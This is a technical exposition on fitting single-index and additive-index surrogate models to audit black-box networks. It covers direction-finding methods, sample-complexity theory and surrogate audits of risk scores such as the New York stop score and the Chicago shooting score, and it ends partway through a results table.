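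Real tabular data often violate the linearity condition. Suppose F = exp(x₁), with x₁ standard normal, and the network ignores a second input x₂ = x₁² + noise, where the noise has variance 1. Linear regression then gives x₂ a third of the weight of x₁, because x₂ helps the linear fit approximate the exponential's curvature. An auditor who read these weights would wrongly conclude that the network uses x₂. Li (1997), in *Nonlinear Confounding in High-Dimensional Regression*, uses the term "nonlinear confounding" for problems caused by nonlinear relations between inputs.

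The method also fails if the link rises as much as it falls, because E[m′(u)] is then zero. For F = (x₁ + x₂)² with normal inputs, both regression coefficients are zero. The auditor can then try principal Hessian directions, which use the matrix

E[F(x)(xx′ − I)].

For standard normal inputs, this matrix is the average of F's second derivatives, and the auditor takes the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Because the calculation uses only the network's outputs, it picks up the bends in a ReLU network even though the second derivatives are zero inside each linear piece. This method also fails for some links, such as Bruna and Hsu's example m(u) = u³ − 3u, for which the average slope and the average second derivative are both zero.

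### Finding the direction from gradients

An auditor who has the network can compute its gradient at any input by backpropagation, then average the gradients over real records to get a direction. If F is exactly single-index, every gradient is a multiple of β, whatever the distribution of the inputs. In the example with exp(x₁), the average gradient therefore gives x₂ a weight of exactly zero. But positive and negative slopes can still cancel in the average, as they do for (x₁ + x₂)².

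To prevent cancellation, the auditor can average the gradient's outer product instead:

C = E[∇F(x)∇F(x)′].

For a unit vector w, w′Cw is the mean squared slope of F along w. The leading eigenvector of C is therefore the direction in which F is steepest on average. In the running example, the gradient is (1 + x₂, 1 + x₁), so C has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 3 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1), so the method selects (1, 1), which is the best direction.

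For standard normal inputs, a surrogate that uses the leading eigenvector and the best link has a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the other eigenvalues. In the running example this bound is 1, so the auditor knows before fitting any link that the best one will give an R² of at least 2/3. The actual error is 0.5.

The direction in which the output is steepest on average need not explain the most variance. Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-Based Dimension Reduction of Multivariate Vector-Valued Functions*, stress that the method minimises an upper bound on the error, not the error itself, and they give an example in which it picks the worst possible direction. Their function is F = 5x₁ + sin(10πx₂). The sine term never moves the output by more than 1, but it oscillates so fast that its mean squared slope is about 493, compared with 25 for the other term. (The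 exact value is 50π²; the paper gives 526, apparently because its numerical integration was too coarse.) The leading eigenvector therefore points along x₂, which explains 2% of the variance, while x₁ explains 98%. An overfitted network might have small, fast oscillations of this kind.

The table shows the R² that each method's direction reaches with its best link, for independent standard normal inputs and unlimited data. Linear regression and the average gradient share a column because they give the same direction for these inputs. "None" means that the method gives no direction.

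| F | Regression or average gradient | Gradient outer product | Principal Hessian direction | Best single index | Best additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 or 0.17 (tie) | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| x₁² − x₂² | none | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5x₁ + sin(10πx₂) | 0.98 | 0.02 | none | 0.98 | 1 |

For x₁² − x₂², the average gradient is zero and C is 4 times the identity matrix, so every direction is equally steep. With a finite sample, both methods would return a random direction. The auditor can at least tell from the equal eigenvalues that something is wrong, but not in the sine example, where the eigenvalues are far apart.

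No method in the table works for all four functions, but at least one works for each. It therefore makes sense to compute every method's direction, fit a link to each, and compare their R² on fresh inputs.

### Gradients from queries alone

An auditor who can only query F can estimate a slope by changing one input slightly:

∂F/∂xⱼ ≈ [F(x with xⱼ + h in place of xⱼ) − F(x)] / h.

Estimating the gradient at one record takes p + 1 queries, and the estimates then replace the exact gradients in either average. If the system reports log-odds to three decimal places, rounding can put the slope off by 0.1 when the step h is 0.01. A step of 0.5 reduces that error to 0.002 but may miss a bend in F. For a yes-or-no input, the auditor should switch the value from 0 to 1, because the gradient describes F between those values, where no record lies.

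If the auditor has only samples, they can also fit a small linear regression around each record and use its coefficients as the gradient. Bruna and Hsu warn that the amount of data this requires can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Improving the direction by least squares

The shortcuts above are best used as starting points. The auditor can then minimise the squared error directly by alternating between the link and the weights:

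1. With the weights fixed, compute each record's index and fit a smooth curve of F against it.
2. With the curve fixed, regress the remaining errors F − m(u) on m′(u)x and add the resulting coefficients to the weights.
3. Rescale the weights to length 1 and repeat.

The second step works because a small change δ in the weights changes the surrogate's output by about m′(u)δ′x. *Adapting for the Missing Link* (Weisberg and Welsh, 1994) proposes an alternating procedure of this kind that starts from a regression with a standard link. Ichimura's semiparametric least squares (1993) instead searches over the weights alone. For each candidate set of weights, it re-estimates the link, predicting each record from the others, and it keeps the weights with the smallest squared error.

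Least squares can find directions that the shortcuts miss. For x₁² − x₂², almost any starting direction leads to x₁ or x₂. But the search can get stuck at a local optimum. In the sine example, x₂ is a local optimum, so a search that starts from the leading eigenvector will probably stay there.

Constantine and colleagues tested starting points on a simulator that computes the drag of an aircraft wing section from 18 shape parameters. They fitted polynomial links to 1,000 simulations, using one to four indices. Starting from the gradient outer product always fit those simulations better than starting from random directions or single parameters. A start based on the gradients of only 10 simulations did about as well as one based on 20,000. But after 20 rounds, all the starting points led to roughly the same error on new simulations, so a good start mainly saved computation.

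With one index, the surrogate's error reached about 25% for some shapes, but a plot of drag against the index still showed drag rising steadily. *Dimension Reduction via Gaussian Ridge Functions* (Seshadri, Yuchi and Parks, 2018) uses the same kind of plot to judge a direction. For log(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), the points fall on a single curve if the three weights are equal and scatter around it otherwise. An auditor should always draw this plot, because the vertical scatter at each index value is the variation that the surrogate misses.

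### Links that can only rise

If the auditor expects the output to rise with the index, isotonic regression can replace the smooth curve. It sorts the records by index and averages neighbouring outputs that are out of order, until the sequence never falls. For example, outputs of 1, 3, 2, 4 become 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4. The auditor doesn't have to choose a degree of smoothness, and the sign of each weight gives the direction of that input's effect across its whole range.

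The drawback is that such a surrogate cannot show the auditor where a network breaks the expected pattern. In the running example, the best link s + s²/4 − 1/2 falls until s reaches −2, a range that contains 8% of the population. An isotonic link is flat over that range, yet R² drops only from 0.833 to 0.830. The fall reflects the network's actual behavior, since raising x₁ lowers F whenever x₂ is below −1, but an auditor would hardly notice its omission from the fidelity score. It is safer to fit an unrestricted link first and impose the restriction only if the restricted and unrestricted curves agree.

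### Adding more index terms

If one index isn't enough, the auditor can add more curves, each with its own weights, which gives an additive index model:

g(x) = c + m₁(β₁′x) + … + m_K(β_K′x),

where each βₖ is now a full list of weights. Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle introduced the classic fitting method, projection pursuit regression, in 1981. It fits one single-index model to F, a second to the errors of the first, and so on. In the running example, the first term leaves an error of 1/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, which is itself a single-index function, so the second term makes the surrogate exact. For x₁² − x₂² the two terms are x₁² and −x₂², apart from constants.

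A few index terms can describe many interactions. With ten inputs, ten index terms can exactly represent any weighted sum of the 45 pairwise products. The auditor writes the sum as x′Ax, where A is a symmetric matrix, and each eigenvector of A defines one index with a quadratic curve.

The explainable neural network of Vaughan and colleagues fits all the terms at once. It works like a neural additive model, except that gradient descent also trains the weights in each index. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights pushes many to zero, and a similar penalty removes whole curves. The model can learn from outcomes or serve as a surrogate for another model.

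In one simulation, Vaughan and colleagues generated data from 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃x₄ + 0.3x₅² plus noise and fitted a model with up to 20 curves. Five curves remained after training: a straight line for x₁ and four quadratics. Two of the quadratics together represented x₃x₄, one with equal weights on the two inputs and one with opposite weights. The mean squared error on new data was 0.0028, close to the noise variance of 0.0025.

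A second simulation used exp(x₁)sin(x₂), which no finite sum of this kind reproduces exactly. The fitted model added a curve in −0.43x₁ + 0.33x₂ to a curve in 0.46x₁ + 0.34x₂. Its error was 0.0122 and the noise variance was 0.01, which implies an R² of about 0.996 against the noiseless formula, compared with 0.76 for the best additive approximation. But nobody would guess the formula from the two curves. Vaughan and colleagues accept this, and distinguish explaining a model's calculations from recovering the process that generated the data. The same distinction applies in an audit, because the two indices describe the surrogate and needn't correspond to anything in the network.

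### How many terms it takes

Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators* that additive index models can approximate any continuous function F on a closed and bounded region. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a surrogate with a finite number of terms K, and suitable weights and curves, that stays within ε of F everywhere in the region.

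The proof goes through polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function on such a region. It remains to write a polynomial as a sum of index terms. The simplest case is

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂/4)² − (x₁ − x₂/4)².

Expanding (x₁ + cx₂)ᵈ gives every product of x₁ and x₂ with total degree d, in proportions that depend on c. With d + 1 different values of c, the auditor can solve linear equations for a combination of these powers in which the unwanted products cancel. The same d + 1 indices work for every polynomial of degree d in two inputs. Finally, the auditor replaces each one-input polynomial with a small network that approximates it.

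Every further input multiplies the number of indices in this construction by d + 1, so p inputs take up to (d + 1)^(p−1) terms. For ten inputs and degree 4, that is almost two million. Phan and colleagues also give a smaller bound: the number of terms never has to exceed the number of coefficients in a general polynomial of that degree. But no construction can avoid the growth entirely. Each term supplies only p weights and d + 1 curve coefficients, and together the terms need at least as many free numbers as the polynomial has. For degree 4, the two limits are:

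| Inputs | Terms a general polynomial needs, at least | Terms that always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 126 |
| 10 | 67 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 426 | 10,626 |

For a function with s continuous derivatives, Phan and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as K^(−s/(p−1)), the best possible rate for sums of this form. With two derivatives, halving the error takes about 2 times as many terms for 3 inputs, 23 times as many for 10 and 724 times as many for 20. These are worst cases. A particular network may need far fewer terms, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will need few enough for an auditor to read. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find good weights and curves, only that they exist.

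### What the extra terms cost in readability

In an additive surrogate, one plot shows everything about an input. In an additive index model, the slope in input j is

β₁ⱼm₁′(u₁) + … + β_Kⱼm_K′(u_K),

where βₖⱼ is the weight of input j in index k. It depends on every curve that uses the input and on the values of all the inputs in those indices. Vaughan and colleagues also plot the effect of each input with the others held at 0. In their first simulation these plots are flat for x₃ and x₄, although the model uses both, because a product is zero whenever either factor is.

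The weights may be arbitrary. The identity for x₁x₂ above gives x₁ four times the weight of x₂ in both indices. Swapping the inputs gives an equally exact identity in which x₂ has four times the weight of x₁. An auditor who reads a larger weight as greater importance would draw opposite conclusions from two surrogates that compute the same function.

In *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019) argue that an additive index model isn't explainable without further constraints, partly because its indices are often strongly correlated or even identical. They require all the indices to be perpendicular, and also penalise rough curves and nonzero weights. The product x₁x₂ then has only one representation, with indices along x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Some ambiguity remains, because x₁² + x₂² has the same form along any two perpendicular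 axes, and any two linear terms can be recombined. The constraint also limits the number of terms to the number of inputs, so the model can no longer approximate every function.

Phan and colleagues measured what sparser weights cost in accuracy. They used 17 geometric measurements to predict the signature, an even whole number, of 243,746 mathematical knots. The models learned from the true signatures and not from another network's outputs. With a single numerical output, the share of new knots they got right was:

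| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 94.7% |
| Eight index terms, no penalty | 91.5% |
| Eight index terms, light penalty | 85.5% |
| Eight index terms, heavier penalty | 69.9% |
| Additive model | 65.0% |

Eight index terms recover most of the accuracy that the additive model lacks, but the unpenalised version has 136 weights to read. Phan and colleagues found that these weights ranked the inputs wrongly. Even with the light penalty, the ranking wasn't fully reliable. In four of ten runs, the measurement with the second-largest average weight didn't improve accuracy when they kept only it and the top-ranked measurement. They recommend models with explicit pairwise terms when a few simple interactions dominate, and index terms when the interactions involve many inputs but only a few directions.

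## How many samples a single-index surrogate needs

For a network with d inputs, a single-index surrogate has d weights and one curve, the link, to estimate, while an additive surrogate has d curves. The single-index surrogate needs few samples when d is small. When d is large, the shape of the link can raise the number of samples needed from thousands to millions, because the direction of the weights must be roughly right before the link can be estimated with much accuracy.

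### A single-index network with few inputs

Suppose that F is a single-index function, F = m(u) with index u = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, and that the inputs are independent and standard normal. The simplest estimate of the direction β is the average of F(x)x over the n samples. Bruna and Hsu show that this average equals E[m′(u)]β plus a sampling error whose variance in each of the d coordinates is of order 1/n. The relative error is therefore about √(d/n), or 1/√n for a fixed number of inputs. In general, no method improves on this rate by more than a constant factor.

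If the weights are known, the link is a curve in one input, so its squared error shrinks at the one-input rate, which is n^(−4/5) for a twice-differentiable curve and n samples. Estimating the weights adds a squared error of order d/n, where d is the number of inputs, because slightly wrong weights shift each index. Ignoring constants, with 5 inputs and 10,000 samples the error is about 0.0006 from the link and 0.0005 from the weights. With a million samples the link's error is about three times the weights' error, and this ratio grows with n, so in large samples estimating the weights adds almost nothing to the total error.

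The 1/√n rate applies even though a network's outputs contain no noise, because the link's curvature acts like noise in a straight-line fit. Least squares with a well-fitted link accounts for that curvature, so the alternating fit can reach a much smaller error on an exactly single-index network.

### The information exponent

The estimate above fails if the link's average slope, E[m′(u)], is zero. To see how many samples other methods then need, we can write the link as a constant plus a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. The first four are

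u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and u⁴ − 6u² + 3.

For a standard normal u, the Hermite polynomials of degree one and above average to zero and are uncorrelated with one another. The information exponent k is the lowest of these degrees with a nonzero weight in the link's expansion. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (Wei, Damian and Lee, 2026) gives k = 1 for a straight line or a ReLU, and k = 2 for u² or |u|. Any increasing link has k = 1, because its average slope is positive. The cubic u³ − 3u has k = 3.

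A large k makes a search hard to start. If a trial direction has cosine c with β, the covariance between m at the trial index and F is a sum of powers of c with nonnegative coefficients, and the lowest power is cᵏ. With 1,000 inputs, a random direction has a cosine of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The lowest power is then 0.001 for k = 2 and 0.00003 for k = 3, so the covariance is nearly flat where the search starts.

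One-pass gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using each sample once, needs about d^(k−1) or d samples, whichever is larger. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* by comparing signal and noise. The average gradient has a component along β of about d^(−(k−1)/2), while a single sample's gradient has a squared length of about d. Averaging n gradients reduces the squared length of the noise to d/n, so the cosine between the averaged gradient and β is about √(n/dᵏ). This exceeds 1/√d, the typical cosine between a random direction and β, only if n is larger than d^(k−1).

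Earlier lower bounds applied to modified versions of gradient descent or assumed a convenient or adversarial form of noise. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves the same bound for standard SGD, up to logarithmic factors. It shows that while the signal is weak, the weights move almost like a random walk, which rarely lines up with any particular direction.

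### Transforming the outputs first

For the cubic link u³ − 3u and d = 1,000 inputs, one-pass gradient descent needs about d² samples, or a million. The auditor can reduce this to order d by replacing each output with +1 if it is above 2, −1 if it is below −2, and 0 otherwise. The cubic exceeds 2 only when u is above 2 and falls below −2 only when u is below −2, so the new outputs never decrease as the index u increases. Their information exponent is therefore 1, and averaging the product of each new output and its input x gives an estimate of the index direction.

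Only 4.6% of inputs get a nonzero output in this case. The squared tangent of the angle between the estimate and β is about 3.9d/n, so 39,000 samples give a cosine of 0.95 when d = 1,000. Cubing the outputs also lowers the exponent to 1, but it needs about 28 times as many samples because a few huge values dominate the average.

The generative exponent k′ is the smallest information exponent that transforming the outputs can produce. Chen and colleagues report that for polynomial links, k′ is 2 if the polynomial is even, meaning m(−u) = m(u), and 1 otherwise. The function u²exp(−u²) has k = k′ = 4, so transforming its outputs doesn't lower the exponent.

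The next table shows sample counts for 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Every formula is at least d. "Correlations" means methods that use the outputs only through averages of F(x) multiplied by a function of x.

| Method | Formula | u³ − 3u | u⁴ − 6u² + 3 | u²exp(−u²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass gradient descent | d^(k−1) | 1,000,000 | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Best method using correlations | d^(k/2) | 32,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
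| Gradient descent using each sample twice | d^(k′−1) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| Best method using transformed outputs | d^(k′/2) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Chen and colleagues give the first gradient-based method for training a two-layer network that needs only the number of samples in the last row, for every k′. That number matches a lower bound for all methods that learn from noisy averages of functions of x and the output. In their simulations with u²exp(−u²), the number of samples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted.

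Sparsity further reduces the number of samples needed. If k = 1 and only s of the weights matter, Bruna and Hsu note that regression with a limit on the sum of absolute weights takes about s·log(2d/s) samples. For 10 relevant inputs out of 1,000, this is about 50 samples, ignoring constant factors. For harder links, Chen and colleagues prove that about s^(k′) samples suffice if s is well below √d. With 10 relevant inputs, u²exp(−u²) would take about 10,000 samples instead of a million.

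### Learning rates, reused samples and noise

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that the third row of the table holds only with suitable learning rates. Gradient descent can transform the outputs by itself. After one step on a sample, the weights contain a multiple of F(x)x, so a second step on the same sample depends on F(x)², F(x)³ and higher powers. If the first step is large, gradient descent can find the direction from these powers, and k′ determines the number of samples needed. If the first step is small, the powers are negligible and k determines the number. Step sizes in between require intermediate numbers of samples. This may explain why the best known bounds for gradient descent with infinitely small steps still depend on k, although it uses every sample throughout training.

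Tsiolis and colleagues also get the benefit without reusing samples. They train a two-layer network by updating the output layer with a large learning rate and then updating the first layer. The first-layer update then contains the squared output. If the square of the link has an information exponent of 1 or 2, as it does for the cubic, the number of samples needed is almost proportional to d.

Wei and colleagues reuse the whole sample differently. They add so much random noise to gradient descent that the weights wander over all directions and never line up with β better than a random direction would. But the weights also drift slightly towards β, and averaging them over a long run cancels the noise and leaves the drift. For odd k, a further pass of ordinary gradient descent from this average brings the total to d^(k/2) samples. For even k, the average itself cancels, so they average the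 products of pairs of weights and take the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix. The method takes a lot of computation. For the cubic, the run has to be longer than d³ units of simulated time, which is a billion with 1,000 inputs.

Noise in the outputs can widen the gap between the number of samples needed in principle and the number an efficient algorithm needs. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, study even links with noisy outputs. They consider the ratio λ of the link's variance to the noise variance. When λ is small, about 1/λ samples per input are enough in principle, but the best algorithm of a broad class needs about λ^(−b), where b is the smallest power of the link that is correlated with u² − 1. For λ = 0.01, that algorithm needs about 100 samples per input if the link is u² (b = 1)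 and about 10,000 if it is u⁴ − 6u² + 3 (b = 2).

An auditor will probably never encounter this problem. The part of F that a surrogate misses acts somewhat like noise, so a best R² of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9, while λ = 0.01 would correspond to a best R² of about 0.01. No auditor would want a single-index surrogate that fits the network so poorly.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a setting closer to surrogate fitting, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's outputs. If nearly all the inputs come from an s-dimensional subspace that contains β, and the link is an even polynomial, the strong model needs about s^(3/2) samples, however large d is. With s = 50, this is about 350 samples, fewer than the 1,000 input variables. An auditor who knew that F depends only on 50 combinations of the input variables could exploit this in the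 same way.

These counts assume normal or nearly normal inputs and a target that really is a single-index model. Even then, the exponents are only a rough guide. Adding 0.1u to the cubic lowers k from 3 to 1, but the average slope is then only 0.1, so linear regression with 1,000 inputs still needs about 600,000 samples to get within 45 degrees of β. Defilippis and colleagues point out that links with k′ above 2 usually depend on exact cancellations. A small change to the link can therefore lower k′, as when changing u²exp(−u²) to u²exp(−0.9u²) lowers it from 4 to 2. A trained network is unlikely to have a link with k′ above 2 by accident, and a credit score whose link always increases has k = 1.

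### When the network is not a single-index model

Most audited networks aren't single-index models, so the auditor wants a surrogate whose mean squared error is close to OPT, the smallest that any single-index model can achieve. Ideally, a method would guarantee an error of at most OPT + ε from a reasonable number of samples. Hardness results make this very unlikely for any efficient algorithm, even with normally distributed inputs and a ReLU link. The obstacle is computation, since searching through all directions would work but take far too long.

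Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors*, gave the first efficient guarantee for an unknown link and an arbitrary target. They assume that the outputs lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, that the link never falls and has a slope of at most 1, and that the weights have length at most B. The inputs only need bounded second moments. If the mean square of the inputs in every direction is at most 1, the error is at most

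a constant × B√OPT + ε.

The square root weakens this guarantee a lot, because OPT is below 1. Suppose F's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, so Var(F) is 0.04, and the best single-index R² is 0.9. Then OPT is 0.004 and √OPT is 0.063. Even if B and the constant were both 1, the guarantee would allow a larger error than the 0.04 from always predicting F's average. It would improve on that baseline only if the best R² were above 0.96. Gollakota and colleagues also prove that the bound must depend on B.

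Their method avoids the squared error at first, because it has local optima. For a given link m they use the matching loss,

∫₀ᵗ (m(v) − F) dv,

where t is the index. For a straight-line link this is half the squared error, and for the logistic link it is the usual log loss, apart from terms that don't depend on the weights. The matching loss is convex in the weights, so it has no bad local optima.

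The link is unknown, so the predictor has to do well on the matching losses of all rising links at once. Such a predictor is called an omnipredictor. A predictor qualifies if its errors are uncorrelated with every input and, among inputs with the same prediction, F averages to that prediction. The last step converts the result back to squared error. If the link's slope stays between a and b, this conversion multiplies the best error by at most b/a. A link with flat parts has a = 0, and for such links Gollakota and colleagues prove only a bound that scales with the square root of the best error.

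*Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2024) reduces the number of samples for omniprediction from at least ε⁻¹⁰ to about ε⁻⁴, or ε⁻² if the link's slope is bounded away from zero. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 or 100 samples instead of at least ten billion. The only assumption about the inputs is that they are bounded, and the matching loss is within ε of the best, with no constant factor. But a small matching loss doesn't guarantee a squared error close to OPT. The predictor also combines about ε⁻² single-index models, or 100 for ε = 0.1, so it can't be read as one curve and one set of weights.

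In *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that returns a single-index model. For standard normal inputs and any increasing link with a bounded slope, they prove that its error is at most C·OPT + ε, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on d or the link. The number of samples grows like d² times an unspecified polynomial in 1/ε, the length of the weight vector and the link's steepest slope.

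Their algorithm groups the records by current index value and, within each group, averages F times the part of x perpendicular to the current weights. If F is single-index and the weights are right, all these averages are zero. Otherwise they tend to point towards the part of β missing from the weights, and the algorithm uses their main direction to update the weights. This update doesn't follow the gradient of any loss.

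An earlier algorithm with a similar guarantee required the link's slope to be bounded away from zero over half its range. Hu and colleagues calculate that this algorithm needs at least d·κ⁴⁴ samples, where κ is the ratio of the steepest slope to the shallowest. For κ = 2, this is about 18 trillion times d, so an algorithm can be efficient in this theory but useless in practice.

### What a constant factor costs

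If the best single-index surrogate has an R² of 0.9, it misses 10% of Var(F). A guarantee of C·OPT then allows a miss of C times 10%:

| C | R² guaranteed when the best is 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 |

The theorems don't give a value for C, so an auditor can't tell which row applies. The fitted surrogate may be much better than its guarantee, and a few hundred fresh queries are usually enough to measure how good it is. Knowing C would still help the auditor decide when to stop. For example, if C were 4 and the fitted surrogate had an R² of 0.6, no single-index model of the permitted kind could have an R² above 0.9, ignoring ε.

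These guarantees cover the worst possible target. For a particular network, the approach used earlier for additive surrogates gives much smaller numbers. Take F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with d independent standard normal inputs, of which F uses only the first two. With unlimited data, linear regression finds the best direction. With n samples, the interaction tilts it slightly. The tilt lowers the best achievable R² by about

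(1 + d/2)/n

on average. Keeping the loss below 0.01 takes about 1,100 samples for 20 inputs and 50,000 for 1,000. The link needs only about as many free terms as one curve of an additive surrogate, so with many inputs most of the samples go towards the weights.

### Choosing which records to query

An auditor may have a large pool of records but be able to query only some of them. In *Agnostic Active Learning of Single Index Models with Linear Sample Complexity*, Gajjar, Tai and colleagues (2024) sample records with probability proportional to their leverage, which is large for unusual inputs. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so the auditor can select all the queries in advance. When fitting the surrogate, the auditor must weight each sampled record by the inverse of its selection probability so that the surrogate describes the whole pool.

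For a link with slope at most L, the method needs about d·L⁴/ε² queries, up to logarithms. With high probability, the surrogate's mean squared error over the pool is at most

C·OPT + ε × (the average squared index of the best model).

This holds for any pool of inputs and any network. An unknown link adds only a factor that depends on the logarithm of the pool's size. With 20 inputs, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 8,000 queries before constants and logarithms. A 2023 result for known links had d²·L⁸/ε⁴, which would give 64 million. If the best link is close to a straight line of slope 1, the average squared index is about Var(F), and with a best R² of 0.9 the guarantee becomes an R² of at least 0.95 − 0.1C, where C is again unspecified. Gajjar and colleagues don't analyse how long the computation takes, although gradient descent seems to work well when the link is known.

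Uniform random sampling can't match this guarantee. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs and, in a pool of a million applicants, each input is "yes" for a different applicant and "no" for everyone else. A random sample of 8,000 would probably include none of those 20 applicants, in which case the auditor would learn nothing about any weight. Leverage sampling would query only those 20, because each has a leverage of 1 and everyone else has 0. Rare traits in real data have the same effect on a smaller scale.

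Gajjar and colleagues report that a guarantee of C·OPT without the extra term takes on the order of 2^d queries in the worst case. For example, suppose the pool contains every combination of d inputs that are each +1 or −1, and F is 1 for one secret combination and 0 for all others. F is a single-index function because, with the secret combination as the weights, the index u is d at that combination and at most d − 2 elsewhere, and the link max(0, u − d + 1) turns these values into 1 and 0. OPT is therefore zero, and a guarantee of C·OPT requires an exact copy of F. But every query returns 0 until the auditor tries the secret combination, which takes about half a million queries on average for 20 inputs and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for 50. With the extra term, a surrogate that always returns 0 is acceptable, because it is wrong for only one record in the pool.

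### Chosen queries for an exactly single-index network

Mathematicians call single-index functions ridge functions and have studied how to recover them from queries at freely chosen points. As few as d + 1 queries can be enough to find the weights, because they estimate one gradient and every gradient is a multiple of β. Keiper (2017), in *Approximation of Generalized Ridge Functions in High Dimensions*, notes that the accuracy depends on the step size used to estimate the gradient, not on the number of queries. The auditor can measure the link directly by querying points along the line x = tβ, where F equals m(t).

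For the cubic link with 1,000 inputs, 1,001 queries around the origin recover the weights almost exactly, because the link's slope there is −3. Another 100 queries along the recovered weight direction trace the link. One-pass gradient descent on random inputs needed about a million samples for the same function.

The method requires a point where the link isn't flat. In *Learning Non-Parametric Basis Independent Models from Point Queries via Low-Rank Methods*, Tyagi and Cevher (2013) measure slopes in random directions at several random points on a sphere of radius 1. For a twice-differentiable link, the number of measurements grows linearly with d, whether or not the weights are sparse, as long as the average squared slope isn't too small. That condition can be hard to meet with many inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a random point on the sphere has an index of about 0.03, so the method mostly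 measures the link near zero. The slope there is about 0.06 for u², but only about 0.0001 for u⁴.

In the worst case, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables, d, however the queries are chosen. *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube* (Doerr and Mayer, 2019) proves this for inputs between −1 and 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The largest error anywhere in that range stays above a fixed constant until the number of queries reaches about e^(d/8), even if the queries are randomized and depend on earlier answers. That is about 270,000 queries for 100 variables and 72 billion for 200.

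The difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know the signs of the weights. Suppose all weights are +1/d or −1/d and the link is zero until the index reaches 1/2. The auditor can see a nonzero value at a corner of the cube only if the corner's signs match at least three quarters of the weights' signs. A random corner does so with probability at most e^(−d/8).

An auditor who knows the signs of the weights avoids most of this problem. A lender usually expects higher income to lower the risk and missed payments to raise it. If the network follows these expectations, the auditor can move all the inputs together from their best values to their worst, which takes the index through its whole range, and measure the slopes where the output changes. Doerr and Mayer cite an earlier result of this kind, which also assumes that a few weights are much larger than the rest. With at least d queries, the error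 shrinks like n^(−r) for a link with r derivatives, as it would with a single input. If the signs are unknown, the error of the best method they give for such weights falls only with the logarithm of n until n is exponential in d, so halving the error can require squaring the number of queries.

The auditor can also use real records. If some applicants fall in the part of the range where the link rises, their outputs differ, and the auditor can measure the slopes at one of their records. If no applicants fall there, the surrogate's error in that part of the range doesn't affect its fidelity on the applicants in the records.

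Chosen queries are much less reliable when the network isn't exactly single-index. In F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the slopes at (0, 0) are 1 and 1, which give the best direction. Reading the link along that line gives an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for the best link. At (1, −1) the slopes are 0 and 2, so the auditor would conclude that only x₂ matters. Changing x₂ from there gives the surrogate 1 + 2x₂, whose R² is −1/3. An auditor should therefore measure the slopes at several real records before trusting any of them. If the slopes aren't in the same proportions everywhere, F isn't a single-index function, and least squares on a sample of real records is the safer way to fit the surrogate.

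## What surrogate audits have found and missed

Tan and colleagues designed *Distill-and-Compare* for auditors who can't query the model. They fit one additive model, with some pairwise terms, to the audited model's risk scores and another to the real outcomes, then look for where the curves differ.

Some differences between the curves will be due to chance, so Tan and colleagues refit both models on many random splits of the data and compute a 95% confidence band for the difference. Both models use the same split each time, so sampling noise that affects them equally cancels. The 95% level applies to each input value separately, not to the whole curve at once.

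The two models also have to be on the same scale. In the Chicago police data, for example, actual risk barely changes below a score of 350 but rises sharply at higher scores. Tan and colleagues first transform such a score so that it is linear in the log-odds of the outcome. This step assumes that the score was well calibrated, so it removes any evidence that the score overstates risk in part of its range.

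### Four risk scores

Tan and colleagues started with two scores whose workings were partly public. The first was a simple published score for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. Using 126,457 stops and 40 inputs, the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input zero. The test was easy because the score is itself additive.

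The second was the Chicago police's score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The police released 16 inputs and said the score uses eight of them. The surrogate's curves were flat for the other eight, which include race and sex. The model of the outcomes did use those eight, so they contain information about shootings that the score leaves out.

The other two scores, the COMPAS reoffending score and the credit grade of the online lender Lending Club, were proprietary. The table shows the typical error of each kind of surrogate, in the units of the score.

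| Score | Range | Straight lines | Additive curves | Curves and pairwise terms | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York stops | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
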